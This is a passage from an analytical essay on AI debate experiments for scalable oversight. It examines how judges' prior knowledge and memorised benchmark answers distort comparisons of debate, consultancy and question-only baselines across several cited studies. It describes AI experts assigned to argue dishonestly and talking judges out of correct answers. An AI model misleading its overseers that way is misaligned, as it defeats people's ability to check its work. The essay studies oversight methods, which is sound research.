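### Relaxing the assumptions

The model treats the known questions as a random sample, but they may be easier than the rest. A plot summary is more likely to cover the ending of a story than a minor character's motive, and experts may also find the ending easier to argue about. Suppose that, without memory, the judge would score 90% in debate and 60% in consultancy on the fifth of questions it knows, and 72.5% and 52.5% on the others. The overall scores are still 76% and 54%. Memory raises them to 78% and 62%, so the gap falls to 16 points instead of the 17.6 the model predicts.

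In general, the measured gap is 1 − *k* times the gap on the questions the judge does not know. Debate therefore still shows an advantage if it helps with those questions, but not if it helps only with questions the judge already knows. The measured PGR is correct for the unknown questions, but these are harder than the set the researchers meant to study.

Some memories may also be false, perhaps because the model confuses two stories. If the judge ignores the transcript on a fifth of the questions but is right about only 70% of them, it will score 57.2% in consultancy and 74.8% in debate. The gap is again 17.6 points because it depends on how often the judge ignores the transcript, whether or not its memories are true. PGR also stays at 0.63 if the judge keeps its false memories even when it can read the full text. But memory no longer raises every score, since debate accuracy falls below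 76%.

False memories also make the question-only baseline less useful as a warning of leaked knowledge. If half of the judge's memories were wrong, its baseline would be 48.4%, which no study could distinguish from 48%, but the difference between debate and consultancy would still shrink by a fifth.

The simple model changes more if the experts can talk the judge out of what it knows. Khan and colleagues write that a judge with relevant knowledge can disregard the transcript entirely, as the simple model assumes, but their early experiments suggest that judges do not always do so. They had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten public benchmarks, with no hidden text. On nine of them, it was less accurate than a single model answering without a debate. The single model had some advantage, because the comparison used the best of several ways of prompting it. Even so, a judge that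 ignored the debaters whenever it knew the answer would probably not have done worse so consistently.

The effect of leakage also depends on which protocol makes the judge abandon the answer it remembers. In a debate, one expert defends that answer, but a dishonest consultant argues against it unopposed. The judge in the earlier example had 90% accuracy with honest consultants and 40% with dishonest ones. If it keeps its memories in debates but abandons them whenever a dishonest consultant argues the other way, its accuracy will be 66% in consultancy and 80.8% in debate. The gap will be 14.8 points, compared with 11 for a judge without memory, so leakage would exaggerate the advantage of debate instead of hiding some of it.

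PGR also changes if debaters sometimes talk the judge out of a correct answer. Suppose this happens with half of the answers the judge knows, and the judge then treats those questions like any others. Debate accuracy will be 78.4%, while the question-only and full-text scores stay at 58.4% and 94%, so PGR falls to 0.56. Debate still beats consultancy in this example. But if debates made judges give up more known answers than consultancies did, a small advantage for debate could turn into a disadvantage.

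A judge might instead be unable to recall the answer but still notice when an expert's claim contradicts the story. Its question-only score would stay at 48%, because a bare question contains no claims to check. If this kind of memory led the judge to the right answer in a fifth of the debates, debate accuracy would rise to 80.8% and PGR to 0.74, assuming the full-text score stayed at 92.5%. Debate would then look more effective than it is, with no sign of contamination in the baseline. The gap between debate and consultancy would probably still shrink, because the memory would help more in consultancy, where there is no opponent to point out false claims.

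An experiment by Khan and colleagues bears on this possibility. Their system labels a quotation as verified if its exact words appear in the story. On 150 questions, they edited finished transcripts so that one side's verified quotations were labelled unverified. With a prompt that stressed the labels, the judge's accuracy was high when the side arguing for the wrong answer lost its verification and low when the other side did. A judge that could recognise the genuine quotations, or check the claims against its memory of the plot, had reason to doubt the false labels in the second case. Accuracy still fell, which suggests that memory did little to keep the judge from being misled, although a firm instruction to trust only verified quotations might override even a good memory.

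### Do stronger judges remember more or judge better?

Prior knowledge can distort comparisons between judges as well as between protocols. Khan and colleagues gave all their judge models the same transcripts and found that stronger models judged debates more accurately. They take this as evidence that more capable judges are better at identifying correct arguments. But a stronger judge could also score higher because it already knows more of the answers, even if it weighs arguments no better than a weaker one.

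The simple model, in which the judge always trusts its memory, predicts that a judge who knew a fifth of the answers would score higher than an otherwise identical judge who knew none. The gain would be 10.4 points on the question alone, 9.2 points in consultancy and 4.8 points in debate, and PGR would be the same for both judges. This model can't explain the results of Khan and colleagues, in which consultancy accuracy barely moved while the other scores rose, the PGR of consultancy fell, and debate's lead over the other protocols grew.

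The fit is closer if the judge gives up remembered answers when a dishonest consultant disagrees. In the example above, such a judge gained 10.4 points on the question alone, 4.8 in debate and only one in consultancy, and the PGR of consultancy would fall from 0.38 to 0.21. The rising baselines could therefore mean that part of the improvement in debate comes from memory. But stronger judges would have to know more answers and also abandon them readily when a consultant disagrees. A simpler explanation is that they are better at comparing two arguments, which helps little when there is only one.

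Khan and colleagues' tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths gives more direct evidence. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time. If a judge answers a question from memory, each debater wins one of the two debates, whatever they write. Answering from memory therefore moves win rates towards 50%, and a judge that relies on it heavily should produce a smaller gap between strong and weak debaters' win rates.

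The gap between debaters was usually wider when GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, decided. When Claude 2.1, with its arguments refined after criticism, debated plain GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude won 86.5% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo judging, 78.7% with Claude 2.1 judging and 70.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo judging. If a judge remembered an answer, true or false, to a fraction *k* of the questions and ignored the debaters on those, the weaker debater would win at least *k*/2 of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo won only 13.5% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo judging, so under this assumption *k* was at most 0.27 on these 291 questions. The real value was probably well below that, because the weaker debater must sometimes have made the better case.

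This does not show that GPT-4-Turbo remembered less than the weaker judges. Random verdicts and a preference for the first or second position also move win rates towards 50%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had the stronger position bias. GPT-4-Turbo had also selected many of the arguments in the tournament, which may have made them especially persuasive to it. But ignoring the debaters is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4-Turbo was the more accurate judge. The limit on *k* would not apply to memories that a debater could overcome or that the judge used only to check claims.

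The judge's confidence also gives a clue to how much it remembered. Khan and colleagues measured how GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy changed as they discarded the verdicts it was least sure of. If it had remembered a fifth of the answers and been surest of those, its most confident fifth of verdicts would all have been right. They report that accuracy was not high even when they kept only a small share of the verdicts, especially in consultancy. Either GPT-4-Turbo remembered less than a fifth of the answers, or it was just as confident of answers the experts had persuaded it to believe. The second explanation is quite possible, because it was overconfident in every protocol.

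### The exchange about Google DeepMind's study

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) summarised debate experiments in which, on tasks with no hidden text, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. In the comments, a reader who was thinking of replicating the work with Llama suggested that leakage might explain this disappointing result, and asked whether the team had checked for overlap between the test tasks and the pretraining data.

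The respondent, who wrote as a member of the team and referred to "our results", doubted that anyone had checked in depth. Checking would be hard and did not seem very important, because the study compared methods and leakage would affect all of them, "hopefully to similar extents". The reader then suggested that debate should beat consultancy if the judge had not seen the material in pretraining, but that the two should perform the same if it had. The reader thought the team had found no difference. The respondent called this explanation plausible but ruled it out as the primary cause. No method had an accuracy near 100%, so the respondent reasoned that the model must not have memorised some of the questions, and the explanation could not apply to those.

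The first argument is right about rankings and, in the simple model, about PGR. But leakage still shrinks the differences between methods, because the same *k* adds more to a low score than to a high one. The argument also assumes that leakage affects every method similarly. If the judge keeps its knowledge when it answers alone but sometimes gives it up after a debate, leakage will favour the condition without debate.

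The second argument works well if debate's true advantage is large. In the table, debate beats the question-only score by 28 points when the judge has no memory. For leakage to reduce this to three points, *k* would have to be about 0.89, which would put the question-only and debate scores at roughly 94% and 97%. If the measured scores are lower than that, leakage can't be the reason such a large advantage disappeared.

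The argument is much weaker when the advantage is modest. Suppose a judge without memory would score 50% on the question alone and 58% after a debate. At *k* = 0.6 it would score 80% and 83.2%. Leakage has reduced an eight-point advantage to 3.2 points, even though neither score is near 100%, and a study with a few hundred questions could easily miss a difference that small. The respondent is right that the advantage still exists on the questions the judge has not memorised, and that in this model leakage can never remove it completely. But a researcher who reports no advantage usually means that the study did not detect one.

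If debaters can change the judge's mind about answers it knows, leakage could remove the advantage completely. In the same example, changing its mind about roughly one in eight of the known answers would be enough. The judge would then treat those questions like any others, and both scores would be 80%. The respondent's argument applies only to a judge that sticks to what it has memorised.

None of this shows that leakage caused the result at DeepMind. Shah and colleagues thought that the models were not very good at judging debates, while the debaters' arguments seemed quite good. The respondent suspected that the prompts mattered more than leakage. Khan and colleagues provide some support for this. When they reworded a small part of their consultant's prompt, consultants gave up their assigned answer on an extra 3% of the questions. With *k* = 0.2, leakage changes the gap between debate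 and consultancy by 4.4 points, so a careless prompt could plausibly matter about as much. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know which answers the judge gets right before the debate and how often it abandons them afterwards.

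## Debates on public benchmark questions the judge may already be able to answer

In some debate experiments, the judge sees everything the experts see, so the experts are useful only if they know more than the judge or reason better. The questions usually come from public benchmarks. For example, GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, includes a question about how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages every 20 minutes. A judge could work out the answer, five, or remember it from training on the published problem. A judge asked whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct might already know enough anatomy to answer.

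The question-only score does not separate knowledge, ability and answer memory, but answer memory is the most worrying of the three. A person who oversees a more capable AI system will also know some facts and be able to work some things out, so a judge that does the same is a fair stand-in. The main drawback of the judge's knowledge and ability is that the experts have less to add. Answer memory makes the judge unrealistic, because nobody will have an answer key to the questions on which they need the system's help.

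### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three of the tasks hide a text from the judge; the other six do not. The last column of the table is an inference from how the tasks work.

| Task | Content | Hidden from the judge | How a judge might answer without help |
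|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story | Memory of the story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article | General knowledge |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions | A specialist's explanation of the answer | Scientific knowledge |
| GPQA | The same kind of questions, with no explanation for anyone | Nothing | Scientific knowledge |
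| MMLU | School and college examination questions | Nothing | General knowledge |
| GSM8KQA | School mathematics | Nothing | Arithmetic and reading code |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic problems | Nothing | Deduction from the stated premises |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing | General knowledge, if it is accurate |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing | Subject knowledge and reading the image |

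Every question has two options. Where a dataset offered several wrong answers, Kenton and colleagues generally picked one at random, and that answer may be easier to rule out than the most plausible one. In GSM8KQA, the options are two short programs that Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote, and only one returns the right number. A judge that has memorized the answer "five" would still have to work out which program returns it, so having memorized the published item helps less than it would in MMLU.

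The experts were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and debates lasted three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. By default, the judges answered without writing out any reasoning. This probably lowers the question-only score on problems that a judge could solve with a few lines of working. A debate transcript may already contain that working, so part of any gain on the mathematics task could come from seeing a written solution rather than from having two experts oppose each other. When Kenton and colleagues let the judges reason first, accuracy mostly fell or did not change significantly. They suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the experts' better reasoning.

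The accuracies appear only in charts, but the text reports which differences were significant at the 5% level. The table shows how debate compared with the question-only baseline.

| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden text | Five text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
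| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image task, where debate did not differ significantly from the question-only baseline (*p* = 0.11). On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text directly.

The results for Gemini Pro 1.5 are the most revealing because the judge and the experts were the same model. Debate helped the judge when the experts had a text it could not see, so it was able to learn from a debate. When the experts had no such text, debate harmed the judge. An expert could then tell it little that it could not have produced itself, but a dishonest expert could still mislead it. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 more informative judges for oversight of a stronger model, and conclude that debate helped them only slightly or not at all.

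A small benefit from debate would be hard to detect with these questions. If debate changed the verdict on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points over the 640 text-only questions with nothing hidden from the judge, and about four points on a single task. A true advantage of three points could easily fail to reach significance even in the combined results. In the earlier example, leakage reduced an eight-point advantage to about that size. The result for Gemini Pro 1.0 is therefore weak evidence that debate doesn't help such a judge.

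Debate beat consultancy on the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, so the reader in the forum exchange about this study was wrong that the two performed the same. But much of that lead may have come from consultancy lowering the judge's accuracy. On the image task, consultancy was significantly worse than the question alone. A judge that ignored the consultant whenever it could already answer the question would not have lost much accuracy, unless its guesses on the other questions had been much better than chance. More likely, consultants persuaded Gemini Pro 1.5 to abandon some answers it would otherwise have given correctly.

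### Where the stronger model is wrong

A judge's own knowledge is most useful when the expert is wrong. To study such cases, Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. They selected existing consultancies where the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini's direct answer was correct 84% of the time. A judge that always agreed with these consultants would therefore score 84% without knowing anything, so the baseline for judge accuracy is 84% rather than 50%.

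The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. They also did worse against consultants that had chosen a wrong answer than against consultants that had been assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because questions that mislead the consultant are harder than average. If so, the judge's prior knowledge is concentrated on questions the consultant gets right, and the share of all questions the judge can already answer overstates how well that knowledge protects it from the consultant's mistakes. Another possibility is that models trained on similar text learn some of the same errors, in which case the judge would agree with the consultant's wrong answer before hearing any argument.

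Adding an opponent helped in these cases. In open debate, one expert defends the answer it believes and the other must argue against that answer. The judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice than in open consultancy, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one. This result is more encouraging for debate than the comparison with the question-only baseline, because it concerns the questions on which a stronger model would mislead its overseer.

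Kenton and colleagues also had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge one-round debates between debaters of different strengths. On tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, more persuasive debaters led to higher judge accuracy. On tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be because judges depend more on what debaters tell them when they cannot see the text. If a judge already knows many of the answers, the quality of the debaters can affect fewer of its verdicts.

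### A hidden article about a familiar fact

In BoolQ, the judge may already know the answer even though only the experts can read the Wikipedia article. Kenton and colleagues group the task with QuALITY because both hide a text from the judge. But they warn that BoolQ's article "may be unnecessary", since language models probably know much more about BoolQ's factual questions than about QuALITY's stories. They recommend BoolQ mainly as a quick check before trying other tasks.

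The question about the cystic duct is from BoolQ. In a debate that Kenton and colleagues print, both experts refer to the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct join. One argues that the cystic duct is therefore part of the common bile duct, so the two are the same. The other argues that if two structures join to form a third, neither can be the same as the third. A judge can reach the correct verdict by reading the quotation carefully, but a judge that knows the anatomy can reach it without the quotation, and the verdict alone doesn't show which happened.

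Combining QuALITY with a task whose answers the judge partly knows can make debate look less useful than it is for a judge that knows none of them. As an invented example, suppose debate would add 28 points on each of the three tasks with a hidden text if the judge knew none of the answers. If the judge already knows 60% of the answers in BoolQ and none in the other two, the advantage on BoolQ falls to 11.2 points and the average across the three falls to 22.4. A combined score therefore needs a question-only baseline for each task.

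GPQA allows a better comparison because it appears in two versions. In both, the judge sees only a question and two options, so its prior knowledge is the same on each question. The experts also have the specialist's explanation in one version, but must rely on what they know in the other. If debate raises accuracy much more when the experts have the explanation, the extra gain must come from that information or from how it changes their arguments, not from a difference in what the judge knew. However, the explanation favours the honest expert because it was written to show why the correct answer is right.

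### Why Khan and colleagues chose a hidden text

Khan and colleagues turned to QuALITY after trying debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge. In the ten-benchmark trial described earlier, debate beat a single model answering alone only on TruthfulQA. This may be because TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit common false beliefs, so an opponent can correct the judge. Some of its questions are also ambiguous, which may be another reason. Kenton and colleagues read 12 TruthfulQA debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly and found that in six the dishonest expert had exploited an ambiguity in the question.

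On all ten benchmarks, GPT-4 scored above 70% without examples or a debate. If the questions had four options, the judge could already answer the equivalent of at least 60% of them, assuming it guessed blindly on the rest. With two options, the figure would be at least 40%. Khan and colleagues therefore tried GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored less than 40% even with some solved examples and the chance to reason before answering. They observed informally that debaters on this benchmark lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive argument and so could not help the judge.

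They also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better after a debate than when it answered alone. They suspected that it was not good enough at weighing arguments and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

Another problem was that many debaters assigned the wrong answer did not really argue for it. On benchmarks such as MMLU, it can be very hard to argue convincingly for a false answer, and a model trained to be honest may concede or point out the error in its own argument. Khan and colleagues could not prevent this by rewording the prompts. If every dishonest debater conceded, the judge would score 100%, whether or not it could judge an argument. Both the debaters' knowledge and the judge's can therefore distort the result. A debater that remembers the published answer may be even more likely to concede, which would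 raise debate accuracy without raising the question-only score.

Hiding a text from the judge avoids questions that are too easy for the judge or too hard for the experts. The researcher gives the experts the information they need, and a judge that has not memorised the story cannot answer without it. A long story also contains quotations that can make a wrong answer seem plausible, so debaters concede less often. Because the gap in knowledge comes from the text, the judge can be the strongest model available. Khan and colleagues considered this crucial because weaker judges often gave confusing results.

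### Separating ability from a remembered answer

BoolQ and MMLU were public by 2020, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA by 2021, so a judge model released in 2024 could have trained on any of them in the same ways it could have trained on QuALITY. This does not show that the judge remembers the answers, and the forum exchange suggests that the team did not check in depth whether it does.

One way to find out is to build a twin set: new questions that test the same knowledge or skill at the same difficulty but have never been published. Ability and general knowledge should help equally on both sets, while answer memory can help only on the published one. Suppose the judge remembers the answers to a fraction *m* of the published questions and otherwise performs as it does on the new ones. If its question-only accuracy is *P* on the published set and *N* on the new set, the formula for the known fraction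 applies, with *N* in place of the guessing rate *g*:

*m* = (*P* − *N*) / (1 − *N*).

A judge that scores 85% on the published questions and 75% on the new ones would have an *m* of 0.4. This is larger than the ten-point gap because the judge could have answered most of the remembered questions correctly anyway.

The researcher can then run debates on both sets. If the judge always gives the answers it remembers, and debate raises accuracy on the new questions from 75% to 85%, then debate should raise accuracy on the published ones only from 85% to 91%. The ten-point gain is the better estimate of what debate adds for an equally able judge that hasn't memorized any of the answers. If accuracy on the published questions rises by less than six points, or falls, the debaters may be talking the judge out of answers it remembers.

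A twin that paraphrases the original question tests whether the judge depends on the exact wording. A judge that remembers the problem in outline may still recognise it, so a small drop in accuracy does not rule out memory. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem is a stronger test. If Joy now has to read 96 pages, the right answer is four hours, and a judge that still answers five is probably repeating the published answer. The researcher cannot change the facts about the bile duct in the same way, so a twin for that BoolQ question would have to ask about a different fact that is about equally well known.

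The main difficulty is making the two sets equally hard. If the new questions happen to be harder, the judge will score lower on them and appear to have memorized the published answers even if it hasn't. It would help to test people on both sets, or a model whose training data ended before the benchmark came out, because neither should score much higher on the published questions if the sets are well matched. The sets also need to be fairly large. With 128 questions in each, a gap between 85% and 75% has a standard error of about five points, so it would be barely distinguishable from zero.

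### Weaker judges on code and logic puzzles

By 2026, newer models made it possible to return to the design that had failed with Claude 2. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on tasks where the judge sees the whole problem. The code task used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+. The logic task used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from examples and produces a grid of coloured cells.

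The stronger model in each pair proposes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both then argue their case over two rounds, and the weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it believes to be false. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. The answer-only baseline has neither a critic nor a defence.

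The study uses macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can look accurate when most solutions are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it reports one. If 80% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved them all would have 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

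| Task | Debaters (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
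| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The first figure depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points but was still significant.

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling, from the answer alone, whether a solution was correct. In those pairs, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's own. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic had no meaningful lead. The judge's own solve rate does not explain where debate helped, since the most capable judge on the code task gained from it and the two weaker ones did not.

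The study's explanation also requires the judge to check what the critic claimed. Transcript reviewers recorded how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had done some checking itself. In the three pairs that gained, the rate was at least 78% in every condition. For gpt-oss-20B, it fell from 82% after a full consultancy to 31% after a full debate. That judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. The study treats its explanation as a hypothesis because it has only five pairs. The same two pairs failed both requirements, so their effects cannot be separated.

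Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. The gain was largest on incorrect solutions, which judges approved too readily after a consultancy. These results suggest that a judge who can do part of a task can still benefit from an expert if the expert finds errors the judge would miss.

Memorised answers could affect the two tasks differently. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC puzzles, so it could recite the solutions to at most about one in eight. It might recognise a correct grid that it could not reproduce, but widespread recall is unlikely. The code judges solved more than half of their problems, and their solve rates do not show how much of this was memory. A large debater may also remember more solutions than its smaller judge, so part of the critic's advantage on the code task might disappear on new problems.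 The ARC results are therefore better evidence that debate can help with reasoning, though they come from fewer problems.

Errors in a benchmark can make a judge that remembers the answers appear to have good judgement. While running debates on another code benchmark, BigCodeBench, the researchers found mismatches between the written specifications and the tests used to mark solutions. On such a problem, a judge that remembers which solution passed could score better than one that correctly follows the specification.

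### Is the information gap artificial?

Kenton and colleagues write that hidden-text studies limit the judge "artificially". Future AI systems may surpass people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in what they have read, and a protocol that conveys facts from a story may not convey an understanding of a difficult proof. They also question the tool that verifies quotations. It seems to contribute more to accuracy than the arguments do, and people supervising a much more capable system may have no equivalent. Extra rounds did not improve debate accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that QuALITY may not reward pointing out flaws in an opponent's case, which is central to why debate is supposed to work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, so some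 of the gain may come from finding evidence and not from better checking of arguments.

One practical reason to hide a text is that Khan and colleagues found that debate made judges more accurate overall only in that setting. There is also a good scientific reason. The researcher decides what the experts know and can be fairly confident about what the judge does not know, so an improvement over the question-only baseline is easier to attribute to the experts. With a public benchmark, a null result could mean that the arguments were useless, that the judge had little left to learn, or that it learned from some debates and was misled by others. Kenton and colleagues count QuALITY's controlled information gap and plausible wrong answers among its advantages. Hiding the text also resembles some real situations, since someone who asks an AI system about ten thousand documents they have no time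 to read is in much the same position as a QuALITY judge.

The critics are right that success with a hidden text is not evidence that debate will help with difficult reasoning. When Gemini Pro 1.5 was both judge and debater, debate helped on tasks with a hidden text and hurt on the other kind. Still, as the defenders argue, the disappointing results on public benchmarks are difficult to interpret without knowing what the judge could already answer. The ARC experiments suggest addressing both concerns by showing the judge the whole problem but choosing problems it can rarely solve. Such problems are becoming hard to find. Before settling on its two tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* surveyed the available benchmarks and rejected most of them because models already did too well or the answer labels were unreliable.

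## Human judges with knowledge or beliefs about the subject

People do not train on QuALITY, so most of the ways a model can come to know a story do not apply to human judges. But people, unlike prompted models, remember earlier sessions, and some have studied the subject of the debate or worked in it. Others are fairly confident in false beliefs about it, and their accuracy on the question alone can fall well below 50%. People also vary more than repeated runs of one model do, so an average near chance may combine judges who know most of the answers with judges who are wrong about most of them.

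### One question per story

Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. They drew several questions from some stories, so without this rule a judge could have used quotations from one debate to decide another about the same story. The rule as they describe it covers only judging, but their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and debaters had read the stories they argued about. A study with this design therefore also needs to stop people from judging stories they have already debated.

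Khan and colleagues avoided this problem because their debaters were models and their human judges only judged. The main test used one question per story. The 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, or about 45 each, so a typical judge saw almost every question once, in either a debate or a consultancy, with or without the chance to question the experts. Nobody could learn the key evidence from a consultancy and then use it in a debate on the same story. Khan and colleagues had also reduced their pool from 30 judges to 21 based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their choices. Selecting for correct answers instead might have favoured people who happened to know or guess them.

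These safeguards cannot rule out that a judge read the story years ago, nor can they stop a judge from looking it up. Looking it up would be easy because the stories are free online and a verified quotation gives the judge exact words to search for. A judge could also ask a chatbot, and the model's memory of the story would then affect the human's verdict. Carro and colleagues told their participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books, but this depends on participants' honesty. The near-even starting credences in the study by Michael and colleagues suggest that few judges recognised a story from the question alone, though some may have recognised it once the debaters began quoting. Unlike with models, researchers can ask human judges afterwards whether they knew the story.

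### Mistakes blamed on intuition

Both story studies attributed some mistaken verdicts to false hunches and tagged those verdicts "misled by intuition". The table adds the consultancies, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken consultancies with the tag | 24% (6 of 25) | 3% (about 3 of 104) |
| Mistaken debates with the tag | 29% (7 of 24) | 5% (about 3 of 57) |

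The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large. Differing definitions probably account for part of it. Michael and colleagues used the tag when the dishonest debater "plays to judge's false intuition", while Khan and colleagues used it when the judge relied on a wrong intuition or prior. Only the first definition covers cases where a debater appealed to a false intuition but the judge went wrong for another reason, and only the second covers cases where the judge followed a wrong intuition that no debater had mentioned.

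The other tags also differed. Khan and colleagues had a tag for judges who agreed with a dishonest consultant despite having no plausible evidence, and applied it to 14% of mistaken consultancies. Michael and colleagues had no equivalent, so they may have attributed some similar cases to intuition.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference. The dishonest debaters in the earlier study were people, mostly from a university debate team, who could read the judge's starting probabilities and any first thoughts before writing. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, the human judge saw only a finished transcript, so the debaters could not adapt to that judge's hunches.

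The tags therefore can't show how much more often intuition misled one group of judges than the other. Misleading intuition explains few of the verdicts in either study. The seven tagged debates are under 5% of the 154 human debates Michael and colleagues collected, and the three in the later study are under 1% of its debates. Both studies used fiction, so judges had little reason to hold firm views. Michael and colleagues list this as a limitation, because results from judges who began with no strong opinion do not show whether debate works on people who have one.

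### Who counts as a non-expert

In the story studies, a non-expert is someone who has not read the text. Expertise in a real subject comes in degrees, and researchers have used different cutoffs for who counts as a non-expert.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The study used a design called sandwiching. As Carro and colleagues describe it, a non-expert works with an AI system that can do the task but may not share the person's aims, and an expert provides the standard for judging both. The questions came from the exam collection MMLU and a time-limited version of QuALITY. Participants counted as non-experts because they lacked specialist knowledge for MMLU and time to read the story properly for QuALITY.

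People who could question the chatbot did better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot did alone. Beating the chatbot suggests that they contributed something of their own, perhaps by noticing when an answer conflicted with what they knew. The judges' partial knowledge therefore helped the method work. A judge who knew nothing about the subject might have gained less, since anyone who accepts every answer can do no better than the chatbot.

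GPQA, which Kenton and colleagues used as a debate task, is much harder. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), who created it, defined an expert as someone with, or working towards, a doctorate in the question's field. Their non-experts were highly skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on a typical question. The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so by the formula for the known fraction, the non-experts knew or found the equivalent of about 12% of the answers. For the experts the figure is only 53%, so even they would be far from a perfect reference.

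A GPQA non-expert is much better prepared than most people who judge debates. Someone with a doctorate in physics may not know the answer to a chemistry question but can often tell whether an argument about it makes sense. Even if debate helped such judges, it might not help judges with no scientific training. The GPQA non-experts' score is also not a question-only baseline in the sense used for debates, since it includes whatever they learned from the web.

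### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

On a contested subject, judges may have firm beliefs without much knowledge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied such judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. From 650 candidates they recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, acted as the debaters or the consultant. The judges rated each claim true or false before and after the session, and could ask questions during it.

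| Judges' prior beliefs | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The two groups had almost the same accuracy beforehand, so holding the mainstream view of COVID-19 evidently did little to help people judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. If blind guessing is right half the time, each group knew roughly a quarter of the answers, too few to treat the mainstream judges as people who already knew them.

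Rahman and colleagues summarise their results as an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures are differences between the final scores in debate and consultancy. Each group gained about seven points from before the debate to after it. The figure for mainstream judges is large mainly because consultancy lowered their scores. For sceptical judges, 2.7 of the 4.7 points were present before the sessions began, because those judging debates happened to start with higher scores. The 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

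The first ratings also show that consultants often talked judges out of a correct answer. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of mainstream judgements were still correct at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptical ones. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with a consultant often triggers resistance, but their figures imply that judges ended up siding with the consultant in about 60% of the sessions where the two disagreed.

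Many of the correct first answers must have been guesses, which judges have little reason to defend. But judges who gave a correct first answer with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 still switched to a wrong one 26.7% of the time after consultancy and 13.1% of the time after debate. This supports the earlier suggestion that judges may keep more of what they know in debates than in consultancies, which would exaggerate the advantage of debate.

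Each judge completed several sessions, all on COVID-19, and could have used evidence about one claim to assess the next. The rule of one question per story has no simple equivalent when every question is about the same subject.

### True and false beliefs about science

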